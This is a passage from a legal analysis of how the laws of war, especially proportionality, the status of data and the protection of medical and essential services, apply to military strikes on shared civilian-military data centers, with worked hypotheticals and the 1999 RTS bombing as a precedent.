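The two views will often give the same result for a data center. To strike only the military part, an attacker would have to know which hall the army was using and have a weapon that could disable it without wrecking the others. Fire, smoke and water can spread between halls, which may also share power and cooling. Yandex's Sasovo site shut down completely although only part of it burned, but the strike on Kaluga reportedly stopped only some modules. Striking one section of a large data center may therefore be possible, even if striking a single rack is not.

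### Do the civilian parts count as harm?

If the whole building is a military objective, the attacker must still apply the proportionality rule. States disagree about whether destroying civilian servers in that building counts as civilian harm.

According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian part of a building when assessing proportionality, at least when an attacker cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The argument is that the proportionality rule covers damage to "civilian objects", and a building that is a military objective is not a civilian object. Denmark's 2020 military manual takes a similar position.

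Israel and Denmark are more cautious in practice. Israeli military lawyers told Schmitt that their forces try to avoid damaging the civilian parts of such buildings and sometimes decide not to attack. Denmark tells its forces to count damage to the civilian part if that part is of "particular and direct importance to protected persons". Schmitt describes this restraint as policy rather than something the two governments think the law requires.

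The ICRC agrees that the whole building is a military objective, but says an attacker must still weigh harm to the civilian part and to the building's civilian use. One of its examples is an apartment building with a munitions depot in the basement. If harm to the apartments did not count, a fairly minor military use of the building could allow an attacker to ignore their destruction. The ICRC says a number of military manuals support its position. Schmitt thinks the ICRC has misread the manuals, and that they refer to an attack's later effects on civilians elsewhere.

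The ICRC also cites a case about the Old Bridge in Mostar, which Bosnian Croat forces destroyed in 1993. Trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the bridge was a military objective but that destroying it was disproportionate, partly because people in a Muslim enclave could no longer get food and medical supplies. Schmitt replies that soldiers and civilians used the same bridge, so the judges were not deciding how to treat a separate civilian part. The case has lost much of its value as a precedent because in 2017 appeals judges set aside the convictions for destroying the bridge.

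Schmitt's argument from the text is strong, because the ICRC accepts that the building is not a civilian object yet wants to count damage to part of it under a rule about civilian objects. He also worries that the ICRC's approach would encourage armies to use large civilian buildings, because the expected damage might then make an attack unlawful. But he concedes that the American approach can allow an attack whose effect on civilians far outweighs the military need for it, which the proportionality rule exists to prevent.

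Ignoring the civilian parts may also be risky for commanders. Lattimer notes that judges in the Galić case were willing to infer from some apparently disproportionate attacks that civilians were the real target. He thinks judges are more likely to find this if the attacker has not justified extensive civilian damage as collateral.

### A building with a 5 percent military load

Suppose a data center occupies one building and contains 10,000 servers. An army uses 500 of them to select targets from drone footage. Banks, shops and a university use the rest. The military work meets both parts of the test for a military objective.

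| Approach | What is the military objective? | Does damage to the 9,500 civilian servers count? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Israel | The whole building | No |
| ICRC | The whole building | Yes |
| Schmitt, if the attacker can identify and strike the army's servers separately | The part with the army's servers | Yes |
| Schmitt, if the attacker cannot | The whole building | No |

Under every approach, the attacker must count expected harm to technicians inside the building, people nearby and neighboring civilian buildings. It must also count foreseeable deaths and injuries caused by the loss of services. (Whether lost data or a long outage counts as harm in itself is a separate dispute.) If the strike would hurt no one and damage nothing outside the building, the American approach might leave nothing to weigh against the military advantage.

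Under the ICRC's approach, the attacker would have to compare the loss of the 9,500 civilian servers with the advantage of disabling the army's 500. The strike might still be lawful if the army was using those 500 to direct artillery in a major battle, but it would be much harder to justify if they handled routine reports. The army's 5 percent share of the servers is not enough to determine whether the strike is lawful, because it does not measure the military value of those servers.

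Israel's position is also less clear for servers than the table suggests. Schmitt reports that Israel counts damage to civilian objects inside a building, such as furniture. In many data centers, tenants rent space and install their own servers, which technicians can slide out of the racks. Such a server seems more like furniture than part of the building, so Israel's reasoning might require it to count some of the 9,500. Klonowska and Schmitt assume otherwise when they apply the American and Israeli approach to the Amazon sites.

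### Is a strike on a shared site indiscriminate?

Additional Protocol I also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective, those using weapons that cannot be aimed at one, and those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. An attacker would violate this rule by firing inaccurate rockets into a business park because one building there houses military servers, or by flattening a campus in a town to destroy two military buildings that the attacker could have hit separately.

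Moffet and Travers argue that any attack on a data center may be indiscriminate because the center is dual-use. They rely on Rule 112 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which they say would prohibit a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data center if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber method against the military servers. They point out that a physical strike cannot single out particular servers unless they are housed separately, and that military and civilian data may be mixed together.

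As Moffet and Travers describe the rule, the attacker is at fault for ignoring a more focused method. This argument therefore doesn't cover a site where military and civilian work are so thoroughly mixed that no such method exists. Schmitt similarly argues that an army bombarding an area does not violate that particular rule if it cannot strike the military objectives individually.

A guided missile aimed at a building that is a military objective is directed at a specific target. The proportionality rule then governs the expected harm to civilians. If shared use alone made an attack indiscriminate, no one could lawfully attack a bridge that carried both tanks and buses, however important it was to the enemy's army.

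Moffet and Travers' conclusion is more convincing when the attacker has a less destructive option. On Schmitt's view, destroying the whole building would be indiscriminate if the attacker could have struck only the army's hall. If a cyber operation could have disabled the army's servers, a missile strike might violate the duty to take precautions. Under the Protocol, an attack is also indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm is excessive. But whether an attack breaks these rules depends on the circumstances, and not every physical strike on a shared site is unlawful.

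### What if the work moves every few hours?

Some military computing has a fairly stable location. According to The Intercept, Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the US Department of Defense, served by data centers in Des Moines and Northern Virginia. If a building does only military work, it contains no civilian servers to consider. But Google says the Pentagon also uses Google's general public cloud, where the same building may serve many other customers.

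Suppose an army's software runs in Building A in the morning, Building B in the afternoon and Building C at night. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the legality of an attack depends on what "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is doing. He adds that even cloud providers may find it hard to tell which services a data center supports.

The attacker cannot treat the three buildings as one target just because they belong to the same network. If the software runs in all three at once, each is in military use now. If the attacker has reliable evidence that the work will return to Building B tomorrow afternoon, B may already be a military objective by its purpose. But if the provider could send the work to any of the three and the attacker does not know which, military use of each building is only a possibility, which is not enough on the strict reading of "purpose".

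The attacker also has to allow for the weapon's travel time. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour needs almost three hours to travel 500 kilometers, and the army's software may have moved by then. As with backup copies, even a well-timed strike might achieve little if the software restarted in another building within minutes.

The other building might also be in another country. UNIDIR warns that armies' cloud services may depend on data centers in neutral states, and that an attacker who tries to cut off those services could spread the war.

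## Which civilian losses does the law count?

An attacker with a lawful target must still consider the civilian harm it expects to cause. The proportionality rule covers "incidental loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects". Destroying a data center also erases files and stops services, and governments disagree about whether those losses count.

### The clear cases

Civilian deaths and injuries count, whether the explosion causes them or they result later from the loss of a service. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would also treat serious illness and severe mental suffering as injury. Physical damage to neighboring homes and businesses counts too. Whether damage to civilian servers inside the target building counts depends on whether one follows the ICRC's approach or the American and Israeli one.

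Inconvenience does not count as a civilian loss, which Klonowska and Schmitt describe in Just Security as a point of consensus. Much of what Russians experienced after the Yandex strikes was inconvenience. The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine's Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026) quotes a Moscow journalist who could not log in to his Yandex Pay account, and the company was still charging him for a music subscription that didn't work. He made most of his payments with another bank's card.

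Some losses are more serious than inconvenience, but the law still doesn't count them. For example, Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupted dozens of hearings in Russia's commercial courts, according to the outlet Verstka, cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupted Russian court operations* (2026). A long delay in court can ruin a business, but it does not injure anyone or damage an object. The law excludes lost wages and profits for the same reason.

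### Is data an object?

A server is clearly an object, but lawyers disagree about whether the files stored on it are objects too. If they are not, then when an attack destroys a disk, only the loss of the disk counts as "damage to civilian objects", even if the disk held the only copy of a file.

Most of the experts who wrote the first *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, thought data was not an object. They relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". A minority answered that this view would allow armies to delete valuable civilian records, contrary to the principle that the law protects civilians from the effects of fighting. The majority replied that the minority was describing the law as it ought to be rather than as it was.

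In *Military Objectives 2.0*, Mačák (2015) sides with the minority. He points out that the majority appealed to the "ordinary meaning" of "object" without explaining what that meaning was. The general rule for interpreting treaties also requires lawyers to consider a word's context and the treaty's purpose. Mačák concludes that data is an object because it can be altered or destroyed. He also argues that an interpretation can count as existing law before state practice supports it.

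Mačák's reading would not protect all data. Tax records would be civilian objects, but an army's logistics files could be military objectives that its enemy may destroy. Heather Harrison Dinniss reaches a similar conclusion but confines her argument to program code. Mačák also includes the content of files, which matters for data centers because patient records and land titles are content.

The argument that computer files are not objects because they are intangible seems weak. The 1987 commentary's passage on tangibility was meant to explain that a military objective is a thing rather than the aim of an operation, and was not meant to settle the status of computer files. But whether files count as objects depends largely on what states accept, and most have not taken a position.

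*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a UNIDIR report (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), compares the positions governments have published. By the end of 2025, 36 states had issued statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, but only 11 had addressed whether data is an object. Seven, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany, said that it is. Denmark and Israel said that it is not, and the other two said the question needed more study. Most of the states that have taken a side favor protecting data, but seven governments are too few to establish a rule of customary law.

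Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the difference with an imaginary cyber operation in which malware attacks a power grid and causes fires in two data centers. One runs military simulations and the other stores social security records. The attacker must count the damage to the civilian building and its equipment, and must also count the lost records if data is an object.

In a second version, the malware deletes data but causes no physical damage. On the narrowest reading, this is not an attack, so the proportionality rule does not apply. The attacker then has only a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and a duty to respect any special protections. A missile strike is always an attack, so the dispute there is only about which losses to count.

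### A hospital archive and a land registry

Suppose a missile destroys a shared data center that holds the only copies of a hospital's patient archive and a country's land registry. France and Germany would regard both losses as damage to civilian objects. Denmark and Israel would not, but they would still have to count any foreseeable deaths or injuries that resulted.

On the narrow reading, the law counts physical harm that results from losing data, but not the loss of the data itself. Destroying a hospital archive could therefore count for much more than the loss of the disks, because patients may suffer if doctors cannot see their records. Destroying a country's land registry could count as no more than the loss of some disks, because few people would be physically hurt, even though families might spend years trying to prove that they own their homes.

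This result is hard to defend, because a paper registry would be a civilian object and burning it would count as damage. On the narrow reading, a government therefore reduces the legal protection of its records when it scans them and discards the paper. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, notes that essential data increasingly exists in digital rather than physical form.

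Attackers can give the loss of a trivial file as little weight as the loss of a cheap chair, which the law already treats as a civilian object. This is a reply to supporters of the narrow reading, who might object that the broad one would treat the loss of any trivial file as damage.

Backups reduce the loss. If the registry has a complete copy elsewhere, the main harm is the outage while the service is restored. But an attacker cannot safely assume that every tenant has a backup. In March 2021 an accidental fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centers in Strasbourg and damaged another. No one was hurt, but some customers lost data permanently, including the studio that makes the video game *Rust*. At least one business had paid for backups, but OVHcloud had kept them in the building that burned.

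Yandex permanently lost nearly 3 percent of the customer data in its cloud, which shows that such losses can also happen in war. An attacker that burns down a large cloud site should therefore expect some data to be lost permanently, even if it cannot tell whose.

### When a service stops but nothing breaks

After the strikes in the UAE, a bank's app could be down even though its branches and its customers' phones were undamaged. Klonowska and Schmitt say it is unsettled whether such a loss of function ever counts as harm under the proportionality rule.

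Governments have mostly discussed loss of function in a different context, when deciding whether a cyber operation that disables a system is an "attack". Of the 24 states that had mentioned the issue, Biggio and Kastelic count 12 that do not require physical damage, six that do, and six that did not take a clear position.

States differ on when a loss of function counts as an attack. France counts it if the targeted system no longer provides its service, even if the interruption is temporary and reversible. Japan gives the loss of function at medical institutions as an example of an attack. New Zealand requires effects equivalent to those of a physical attack, which Biggio and Kastelic take to mean a permanent loss of function. Israel counts a loss of function only if physical damage causes it or is expected to follow from it, as when a cyber operation cuts power to a military airfield and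 makes an aircraft crash.

These positions concern the system the attacker is aiming at. If France considers disabling a target equivalent to damaging it, it would be consistent for France also to count civilian systems that a missile strike disables incidentally. But this is an inference, and it becomes less convincing further from the explosion. A bank's server in the burning hall is damaged on any view. An intact server in the next building that stopped because it depended on the first one has at least lost its function. It would be a stretch to call a customer's phone damaged when it still works but cannot reach the bank.

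The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) says attackers must assess foreseeable harm to people who rely on information and communications technology (ICT) infrastructure for essential services. But in a separate statement in July 2026, the ICRC asked governments to focus on the limits that apply to "non-physical damage", which suggests that they had not yet agreed on those limits.

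The dispute matters little for an outage of a few hours, which is mostly an inconvenience on any view, but much more if a pension system is down for half a year. Long outages are realistic. DIESL cites an estimate by the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that replacing Yandex's damaged equipment would take around six months.

### From an outage to an injury

Lawyers call later, indirect harm from an attack a reverberating effect. An attacker must count this harm if it is foreseeable and consists of death, injury or physical damage. Earlier steps in the chain of events leading to it might not count by themselves.

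| Lost patient records | Frozen payments | Does this step count? |
|---|---|---|
| The servers that hold the records burn | The servers that run a payment app burn | Yes, except possibly on the American and Israeli approach if they are part of a military objective |
| Doctors cannot see patients' allergies, scans or doses | Customers cannot reach their money | Disputed, as lost data or lost function |
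| The hospital delays treatment | Families cannot buy food and eat what they have at home | Disputed, as the continued loss of a service |
| A patient gets sicker or dies | People go severely hungry or become ill | Yes, if the attacker could foresee it |

The Yandex strikes started a chain like the one in the first column. According to The Insider's *Diabetes patients in Russia lose access to glucose-monitoring apps* (2026), the company Sinocare warned that patients might be unable to activate new glucose sensors or use its apps. Another service, Nightscout.online, had been down since October 8. It lets parents follow a child's glucose readings remotely, for example during school.

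These devices warn patients when their blood sugar is dangerously high or low. Very low blood sugar can cause a coma or death. Some patients have automated systems that deliver insulin based on the sensor's readings, and these may stop working without the data. Sinocare told its customers to leave their existing sensors in place and check their blood with an ordinary glucose meter. The Insider did not report any injuries. On the narrow reading, the loss of the apps would not itself have counted. But if a child had fallen into a coma because a parent missed an alert, that injury would have counted if it was foreseeable to the attacker.

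The chain of effects from the payment outage stopped much earlier. Yandex partially restored Yandex Pay on October 13, five days after the first strike, according to Meduza's *Alice is still chugging along* (2026). Most people can manage for five days with another card, some cash or help from a relative. Klonowska and Schmitt similarly conclude about Dubai that an attacker would not have to count lost access to banking data unless it eventually led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

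Hunger would be a more realistic danger if one company handled nearly all of a country's payments and people had little cash, or if the lost system distributed aid. The ICRC mentions a data breach at an application that people in Palestine use to register with the World Food Programme. If a strike erased a registration list like this, families who depend on aid might miss food deliveries within days.

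A data center outage usually harms patients sooner than bank customers. A patient with diabetes can be in danger within hours, whereas a family without access to its bank account usually has some food at home. An attacker that expects a short outage may therefore have to count harm to patients even if it can reasonably ignore the loss of banking services.

### What can an attacker foresee?

The proportionality rule covers harm that "may be expected" when the attacker decides to strike. Trial judges in the Galić case asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. The attacker does not have to predict every consequence but cannot ignore information it has.

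A data center's civilian tenants are as hard to identify from outside as its military ones. An attacker may know that a building belongs to Yandex without knowing that one of its tenants monitors diabetic children.

But an attacker that cannot identify the tenants can still expect some of them to be important. According to DIESL, Yandex provides cloud hosting for more than 50,000 businesses. An attacker could not reasonably assume that none of these businesses affects anyone's health.

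Ukraine could also have known from public information that some Russian data centers handled data from glucose monitors. Russia's digital ministry had put Sinocare's iCan sensors on a "white list" of services that should keep working when the authorities restrict mobile internet. The Insider reports that the ministry said the glucose monitoring systems on the list processed their data only inside Russia. The list did not identify the buildings involved.

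Nightscout.online failed on the day Ukraine hit Sasovo, and its operator blamed an incident at a Yandex data center. If Ukraine knew this before it struck Vladimir a few days later, it had more reason to expect medical effects from the second strike than from the first.

Researchers can measure some dependence on cloud companies from public internet records, which show who handles an organization's email. DIESL examined these records and found that in 2025 about 11 percent of public-sector domains in Tajikistan and 7 percent in Kazakhstan appeared to use Yandex, as did about 6.5 percent of private-sector domains in Belarus. Yandex sells email together with office software, so these organizations could also lose their files and calendars.

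In Russia itself, only about 5 percent of the public-sector domains in the sample appeared to depend directly on Yandex for email or web content delivery. Others may depend on it through other companies. The data shows which organizations use Yandex's services, but not which building serves them or whether anyone would be hurt if the services stopped. It also shows that the affected civilians may live outside the country at war. The proportionality rule makes no exception for foreigners, so a foreseeable death in a Kazakh hospital should count too.

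Better software may make more harm foreseeable. The independent legal researcher Geairon (2026) argues that AI systems that help commanders make decisions leave the law unchanged but change what commanders can anticipate. An army whose software can trace hospitals' dependence on a cloud region would find it harder to claim that patients' deaths were unforeseeable. Geairon also warns about gaps in the data and relying too much on technical results. If the software leaves out hospitals that buy their computing through another company, its estimate of the expected harm will be too low.

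### Smoke and pollution

A burning data center can also injure people who have never used its services. Backup batteries, diesel fuel, plastics and circuit boards can give off toxic smoke. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), explains that data centers often stand in populated areas and that the pollution risks are poorly understood. CEOBS cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026. Coverage of the recent attacks has focused on lost services and infrastructure resilience.

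If the smoke makes neighbors or firefighters ill, that is an injury. If polluted water from the firefighting ruins a farmer's well, that is damage to a civilian object. Both losses count regardless of how the disputes about data and function are resolved.

The difficulty is again foreseeability. An attacker probably cannot estimate how many people might develop a lung disease years later, because there is so little research. But it can foresee that thick smoke from burning batteries would endanger people in nearby apartment buildings, and it can check the distance and the wind.

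Additional Protocol I also bans attacks that may be expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and a fire at one data center is very unlikely to cause such damage.

### Hospital data in someone else's building

Parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical services at all times. This duty can also forbid interference with a hospital's files, whether or not the operation counts as an "attack" or the data as an "object".

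Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, reports growing recognition that the rules protecting certain objects and activities extend to the data they rely on. The ICRC also sees governments coming to agree that they must respect and protect medical services when they use digital technology in war. Patient records therefore have firmer legal protection than land titles or bank accounts.

But this protection does not make a commercial data center a medical unit, because such units are organized for medical purposes and the data center rents computers to any paying customer. If an army runs its targeting software there, the building can become a military objective even though a hospital keeps its archive there too.

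A hospital may therefore weaken the protection of its records by moving them to the cloud. A server in the hospital's basement shares the building's special protection, unless someone uses the hospital for acts harmful to the enemy. In a shared data center, an attacker still may not aim at the hospital's servers and must count the foreseeable harm to patients, but it may be able to destroy the building lawfully because of another tenant's activities.

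It is less clear whether a state that does not regard data as an object must count the loss of the burned records as harm in itself. The duty to respect medical services suggests that it should, because protecting patient records would mean little if an attacker could give no weight to the loss of a whole archive. But the proportionality rule mentions only people and objects, which suggests that the state need not count the loss.

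Zhou also mentions work on a "digital emblem", which would identify protected systems online as a red cross on the roof identifies a hospital. The emblem could help a cyber operator who is already inside a network and can see it, but a drone operator would need someone to check the network first and pass on the information.

### Software for food and water

Under Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, a party may not attack, destroy, remove or "render useless" objects "indispensable to the survival of the civilian population", such as crops, livestock and drinking water installations. If someone wipes the control software of a water plant's pumps and the pumps stop, the plant is useless even if every pipe is intact. The ban therefore covers some losses of function that might not count as damage under the proportionality rule.

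Zhou says the protection must also cover the data and ICT infrastructure that these objects need to function. The *Tallinn Manual* does not count the internet as a whole as indispensable to survival, but it accepts that the computer systems that a drinking water installation depends on could be. If a water company runs its pumps with software in a rented data center, an enemy may not destroy that software to leave the population without water.

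Most of what a data center hosts is less directly tied to survival. After the Yandex strikes, two Russian federal systems for veterinary oversight and pesticide tracking went into emergency mode, according to The Insider. These systems help keep food safe, but farmers can still harvest crops and people can still eat them while the systems are down. Article 54 probably does not cover a payment app, because it is a way to buy food and not food itself.

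The ban also depends on the attacker's purpose, which must be to deny civilians the food or water that keeps them alive. If an attacker bombs a data center to stop an army's targeting software, and the strike also shuts down the water company's pumps, the attacker does not have that purpose. Article 54 would probably not prohibit the strike, but the attacker would still have to count any foreseeable illness or deaths from the lack of clean water.

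## When is the civilian harm too great for the military gain?

Under the proportionality rule, an attack on a data center that qualifies as a military objective is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck's ICRC study of customary law lists this as a customary rule for both international and non-international conflicts. The rule compares the harm that one attack will probably do to civilians with the military advantage the attacker will probably gain from it. It does not compare the size of the strike with that of the one that provoked it, or the number of people each side has lost.

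### What the words require

"Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to a forecast, so judges have to disregard what they learned from the attack's outcome. If an attacker reasonably expects a building to be empty and thirty people die because of an unannounced visit, the attack may still have been lawful. If the attacker expects to kill thirty people for a trivial military gain, the attack is unlawful even if, by luck, everyone has gone home.

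In 2016 about twenty specialists, many of them military lawyers, met for two days in Quebec to discuss the proportionality rule. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records their views without attributing them to individuals. They agreed that a "concrete" advantage has to be real and quantifiable, although it can be small. Most thought the chance of success matters too. In their example, if there is a 50 percent chance that an enemy commander will be in a building, the attacker may count his possible death as an advantage, but with less weight than if his presence were confirmed. The same reasoning would apply to an army's software that may have moved to another site by the time the missile arrives. Some participants added that an extremely unlikely gain does not count at all, however large it would be.

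The participants disagreed about what makes a military advantage "direct". One wanted the advantage to follow from the attack in a single causal step. Others thought this unworkable and required only that the attack itself bring about the advantage, without depending on some outside cause. On either view, disabling the machines that control an enemy's artillery is a direct gain, but getting the cloud company to cancel its contract with the army is not, because the company would still have to decide to do so. Delay alone does not rule out an advantage, and several participants said that destroying a weapon the enemy is saving for later is a direct gain now.

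The proportionality rule requires only the military advantage to be "concrete and direct." Several participants pointed out that the rule sets no such limit on which civilian harm counts, so foreseeable indirect deaths are included.

Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on how it compares with the military gain, not on its size alone. The British military manual treats an attack on a munitions factory as proportionate if the only civilian harm is the death of the factory's workers, who might number in the hundreds. But one death could be excessive if the attacker gains almost nothing.

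### No formula

The law does not specify how much civilian harm a given military gain can justify. At a training course in 2007, Wright, who was preparing to deploy to Iraq with the US Army, asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. The panelists, an Israeli military planner, an ICRC lawyer and an American commentator, gave answers ranging from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was unreasonable. There is no common unit for comparing the deaths of technicians with a delay in artillery fire, so the image of a pair of scales, which *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* (Boogaard, 2019) calls tempting, is misleading.

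The usual standard is the judgment of a "reasonable military commander". It comes from a committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would value lives and military gains in the same way, or that commanders from different armies would always agree in close cases. But it thought commanders would agree in many other cases. For example, bombing a refugee camp is unlawful even if the refugees are knitting socks for soldiers, but a farmer plowing nearby does not make it unlawful to bomb an ammunition dump.

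Most court decisions on this question concern fairly clear cases. In the Galić case, the trial judges found that shelling a football tournament in Sarajevo would be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The crowd of about 200 included off-duty soldiers but also many children.

The Quebec group had more trouble with an imagined strike on the leader of Islamic State that would also kill two junior commanders and about fifteen civilians, destroy a house and damage a school. One participant felt there was no straight answer. Some participants had seen different armies give radically different answers to the same training scenario.

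Armies have tried to make these decisions more consistent. Some rank the expected harm and gain as low, medium or high, and reject any attack that combines high harm with low gain. Others require a senior officer to approve any attack expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. That number is an internal policy and does not determine whether an attack is lawful.

The rule is so vague that in many cases two honest officers could decide differently without either being clearly wrong. It still rules out the worst attacks and forces the attacker to say in advance what a strike is for. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that the interests of civilians should prevail when there is reason to hesitate.

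### One strike or the attack as a whole?

Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared when they joined Additional Protocol I that they would judge military advantage by the attack as a whole rather than by isolated parts. In the standard example, the Allies bombed bridges and airfields around Calais in 1944, mainly to make Germany expect an invasion there instead of in Normandy. Each raid achieved little by itself, but together they helped deceive the German army.

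The same reasoning applies to an army that runs its software at several data centers. An attacker with a real plan to destroy all of them may count the gain from stopping the software altogether, but it must also add up the expected civilian harm at every site.

The Quebec participants agreed that an "attack" in this sense must be a finite operation. Some warned against counting the value of winning the war as part of the military gain, since almost any number of civilian deaths would seem acceptable in comparison.

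### A worked example

The following case is invented, including all the numbers.

Suppose an army uses a commercial data center to analyze drone footage during a major offensive. The software identifies 40 new targets a day for the army's artillery. (This is a modest number. Buzatu cites reports that AI-enabled systems helped American forces identify and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours.) The same hall holds servers for three hospitals, two banks and a city's water utility. Twelve civilian technicians work there at night and sixty during the day.

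The enemy has confirmed the military use and plans to destroy the hall at night with a missile that will probably kill everyone inside. It expects that restarting the analysis elsewhere will take the army six weeks. The hospitals have working backups, the water utility can run its pumps by hand, and the banks' customers can manage with cash and other cards. Each row after the first changes one fact.

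| Version | Expected civilian deaths | Target analysis lost | Is the harm excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | Six weeks, or 1,680 targets | Probably not |
| The army can switch sites in twenty minutes | 12 | Less than one target | Almost certainly |
| The hospitals have no backups | 32 to 62 | Six weeks | Reasonable lawyers would differ |
| The missile hits during the day | 60 | Six weeks | Reasonable lawyers would differ |

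In the starting case, twelve deaths are a serious loss, but the strike would deprive enemy artillery of its main source of targets for much of an offensive. Klonowska and Schmitt write in Just Security that destroying advanced processors that run military AI may bring a considerable advantage. Judging by past practice, many military lawyers would probably accept the strike. In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor considered an air strike in Afghanistan on fuel tankers and senior Taliban, and concluded that even dozens of expected civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate. Lawyers who also count damage to the civilian servers in the hall would find more harm, but probably not enough to change the result.

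**Twenty minutes or six weeks.** With fast failover, the same twelve people die for almost nothing. The software produces one target every 36 minutes, so a twenty-minute gap may not cost the artillery a single one. The army would also lose some hardware, which is a real but small gain for the attacker. (On one view of backups, there might be no definite advantage at all, and the hall would not even be a military objective.)

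Timing could reverse this answer if, for example, the attacker's troops were crossing a river during those twenty minutes, exposed to the artillery that the software directs. The interruption might then save hundreds of soldiers. Several states count the safety of their own forces as part of the military advantage, and on that view the strike could be lawful. Others object that this lets an army accept more civilian deaths to protect its own soldiers. Destroying the backup site in the same operation would restore the six-week gain, but the people killed there would add to the civilian harm.

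**Hospital backups.** If there are no backups, the attacker's medical advisers expect 20 to 50 patients to die because doctors have lost their records. The attacker must take this estimate into account even though the range is wide. The Quebec group discussed a similar problem, in which a commander knows that a hospital has generator fuel for a week but not whether more will arrive. The participant who raised it could not say how to measure the harm but thought the commander had to consider it.

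Lawyers would disagree about this case. Some might focus on the low end of the range and others on the high end. Some might think six weeks without target analysis would decide the offensive, while others might expect the army to go back to human analysts within days. Even if they agreed on every fact, they might disagree about whether 40 or 50 deaths were too many.

An attacker might also argue that the cloud company or an aid agency would quickly restore the hospitals' systems. Most of the Quebec participants opposed relying on repairs after an attack, because fighting could prevent the repairs and the people expected to make them might change their minds. A few would have allowed this if repairs could reasonably be expected. A backup that is already running is different because it limits the harm without repairs.

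The presence of a night shift does not make a data center immune from attack. Schmitt says the same in Just Security about the Wildberries warehouses, and adds that Ukraine may have chosen the early morning because fewer people would be there. Waiting until night could reduce the military gain from striking a barracks, since fewer soldiers may be inside, but a data center's servers are in their racks at any hour. If a strike would kill 60 people by day and 12 at night, the extra deaths by day would bring no extra military gain. Even if 60 deaths were not excessive, a lawyer would have to ask why the attacker had not waited, because the separate duty to take precautions requires attackers to reduce civilian harm where feasible.

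### The Serbian state broadcaster

No court has ruled on whether a strike on a data center was proportionate. The closest precedent is NATO's bombing of Radio Television of Serbia (RTS), the state broadcaster, in the center of Belgrade. Missiles hit its main studio at 2:20 a.m. on April 23, 1999, while staff were at work. The ICTY committee estimated that 10 to 17 people died. Broadcasts reportedly resumed within hours.

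NATO justified the attack on the broadcaster RTS by saying that Yugoslavia's military and civilian communications shared the same network, and that RTS facilities relayed signals for the army and the special police. On the same night, it hit radio relay towers, as well as transformer stations that powered the air defense system. But NATO officials also called RTS part of President Slobodan Milošević's propaganda machinery.

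The committee accepted the first reason, agreeing that an attack actually aimed at disrupting the military network was lawful. It found the second more doubtful, because propaganda that merely supports a war effort does not make a station a military objective. Assuming the studio was a lawful target, it concluded that the deaths were "unfortunately high but do not appear to be clearly disproportionate". It considered the strike part of an integrated attack on a communications network too complex to disable in a single strike. In 2000, it recommended that the prosecutor not open an investigation.

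The committee was less sure about the warning. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty International that a specific warning would have endangered the pilots, yet foreign journalists had apparently heard that an attack was coming. Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, blamed Yugoslav officials for not evacuating the building.

Amnesty International's *NATO Violations Must Be Investigated* called the bombing a deliberate attack on a civilian object and a war crime. Amnesty's main criticism also covered proportionality. It found it hard to reconcile the rule with the result, which a passage quoted in Democracy Now!'s *NATO's War Crimes in Yugoslavia* describes as 16 civilians killed to interrupt night-time television for about three hours. NATO's secretary-general, George Robertson, denied the accusations and said the alliance had "scrupulously adhered to international law", according to RFE/RL.

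Amnesty and the committee were measuring different gains. If NATO gained only three hours without Serbian television, the attack resembles the hypothetical strike on a data center with twenty-minute failover. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, later said that NATO had expected the Serbs to have other ways to broadcast. If the studio was one of many links in an air defense network that NATO was dismantling, the gain was much greater.

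The committee counted the advantage of attacking the whole network but did not add up the civilians killed in all the strikes on it. It also relied mostly on public documents and tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest, even though NATO had answered the prosecutor's questions about specific incidents only in general terms. It never established the most important fact, how much military traffic passed through the studio. The case shows how a lawyer might defend a strike on a data center with good backups, but it is weak authority that such a strike would be lawful.

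### When is a commander a criminal?

The committee asked whether the deaths were *clearly* disproportionate because it was advising on criminal charges. A state breaks the proportionality rule if the expected harm is excessive. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a higher threshold for convicting an individual. The accused must have intentionally launched the attack knowing that it would cause harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage.

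Arai-Takahashi explains in *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* that one attack can raise the questions of whether the state is responsible and whether the soldier is guilty. The answers may differ. In the invented case with fast failover, suppose the attacker's intelligence service had a report describing the backup site, but nobody showed it to the general who ordered the strike. The state has probably broken the rule, since it had the information and a reasonable commander would have received it. The general did not know that twelve people would die for a twenty-minute interruption, so a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove the crime.

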